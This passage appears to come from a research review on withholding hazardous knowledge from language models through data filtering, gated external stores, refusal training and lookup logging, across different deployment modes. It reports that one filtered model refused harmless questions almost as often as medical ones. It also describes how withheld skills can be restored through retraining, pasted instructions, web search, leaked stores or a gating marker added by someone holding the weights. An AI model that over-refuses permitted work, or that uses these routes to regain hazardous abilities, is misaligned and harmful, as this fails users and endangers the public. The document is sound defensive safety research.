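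O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A model can write an insult or agree to a harmful request without knowing any particular fact, and it can pick up these habits from almost any large body of text. Details about a virus come from a few documents, so removing them makes a difference. This explanation fits the results on persuasion, where the model's general ability to argue mattered more than any single fact.

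Rathi and Radford found that a filtered model can still learn to refuse, but how well it does so depends on how the filter works. They trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with blank markers declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. It may have declined them simply because the medical words were unfamiliar to it. The model trained with document filtering did much worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

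### Four kinds of knowledge

How much protection a developer gets depends on what is missing from the weights and who can put it back.

Anyone who can find a public fact can give it back to the model by pasting it into the conversation or training the model on it. Leaving the fact out of the weights still makes the user do more work, which may matter for people who don't know what to look for. In the laboratory trial, many novices chose the wrong DNA even though they had the internet. But a capable model with a search tool could do much of the searching for them.

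A restricted fact, such as an unpublished protocol or an unreported software flaw, stays out of a model's reach only as long as its owner controls access to the store. Any confidential record has the same protection, which ends when someone leaks a copy. A model may also work out a restricted fact from related ones, as Houliston and colleagues' models did with family members' addresses.

General skills such as reading, reasoning and programming have to stay in the weights, because the model needs them to use the store. If most of a model's ability to hack comes from general programming skill, as Carlini and colleagues believe, restricting access to the store would not remove that ability.

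Filtering training data may prevent a model from learning a specialised skill, but the skill's beneficial uses are then lost too. For example, a model that can't reason about viruses can't help design a vaccine. In the protein study, leaving out particular viral families mostly harmed predictions for those families, which suggests that some skills of this kind don't appear by themselves. But related training can restore part of such a skill. When the researchers trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its predictions for viral proteins closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's starting level. Written instructions could have a similar effect, as skill files did for agents that already had the underlying abilities.

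### Three ways to deploy a model

The protection also depends on whether users have the weights and whether the model can search the web. These assessments are a judgment from the experiments, since no study has tested all the combinations:

| What the developer wants to withhold | Published weights | Hosted model without web access | Hosted model with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public fact | Very little protection. Users can supply the fact or retrain the model, and nobody sees them do it. | Some. Users have to find the fact and paste it in, where the provider can check for it. | Little, unless the provider screens search results. |
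| A restricted fact in a controlled store | Good, if the developer doesn't publish the store. | Good. The provider decides who can look it up. | Good until a copy appears on the web. |
| A general skill | None. | None from the store. The provider can still refuse requests. | None from the store. The provider can still refuse requests. |
| A specialised skill that filtering prevented | Moderate. It lasts until someone with suitable data retrains the model. | Good, except where users can supply instructions that replace the skill. | Weaker. The model can look for instructions and examples itself. |

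Resistance to retraining matters most for published weights, because the developer can't take them back. Users can also attach any search tool to a published model, which exposes it to everything in the last column, with no provider to screen the results. Users of a hosted model can't change its weights unless the provider sells that service, so the main risk is what enters the context.

Keeping hazardous knowledge outside the weights gives the most protection when the model is hosted and has no web access, but such a model is also the least useful product. A provider could compromise by allowing web search except on hazardous subjects. It would then need a reliable way to recognise those subjects, which is the same problem as in filtering training text.

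### Refusing, logging and correcting lookups

*Deep Ignorance* proposes that a provider could let its model consult a database of hazardous but useful knowledge only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher and an anonymous customer would then use the same weights, but the software would block the customer's lookups.

Other designs control access by giving people different models. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users, and found that the developer could add the missing subject back without training from scratch. Shilov and colleagues' method produces both versions from one training run. Two versions are manageable, but separate permissions for ten subjects could require up to 1,024 versions. An external store or a model with a removable part for each subject needs only a list of permissions.

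Another approach leaves the knowledge in the weights. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to give hazardous answers only when a special marker appears at the start of its reply, and to refuse otherwise. The provider's software adds the marker, and a user who pastes it into a question gets a refusal. This avoids Co-LMLM's failed lookups. But it suits only hosted models, because anyone with the weights could add the marker. The owner also can't read or edit the knowledge as they could in a database.

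A store can keep a log of who looked up what. When an ordinary model answers from its weights, the provider can save the conversation but has to guess what knowledge the model drew on. With the more specific log of lookups, the provider could spot a worrying pattern in requests that each seem harmless. Rathi and Radford expect a related benefit from filtering, because a model that doesn't know a dangerous subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give monitoring software more text to check.

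Logging has drawbacks too. A record of everything a doctor looked up about patients is itself sensitive. Many people who look up a dangerous virus are trying to treat or prevent a disease, so someone has to investigate the alarms. Logging also stops working if a user obtains a copy of the store and runs it privately.

Owners can correct external knowledge whether or not it is secret. If a drug's recommended dose changes, the owner can edit the record, and the next lookup returns the new dose. Deletion worked similarly for the invented authors in the LMLM store. For a hospital or a law firm, being able to correct and delete records may be a better reason to keep knowledge outside the weights than protection against misuse.

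### What a capable model can do with other libraries

The main argument against relying on a store is that a model with strong general skills can look up what it doesn't know in any source it can reach. A provider controls its own database, but not journals, textbooks or files on a user's computer. As models get better at searching and at using long documents, gaps in their memory will matter less. The experiments on filtered models can't show how fast this will happen, because those models were too weak to carry out a long search.

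A restricted store also gathers hazardous material in one place. If it leaked, an attacker could give the documents to a model to read or use them to retrain one, and a lack of good data seems to be the main obstacle to retraining. A developer might do better to leave the most dangerous documents out of the store, though this would make it less useful to the experts it was meant for.

For public knowledge, the remaining option is to control the sources. The protein researchers conclude that filtering may need to be combined with limits on who can obtain the models or the data needed to retrain them. They find their results encouraging for data limits because their models needed sequences from a viral family to predict that family well. Limits on data could work for sequences that laboratories have not yet released, but they would do little about those already in public databases.
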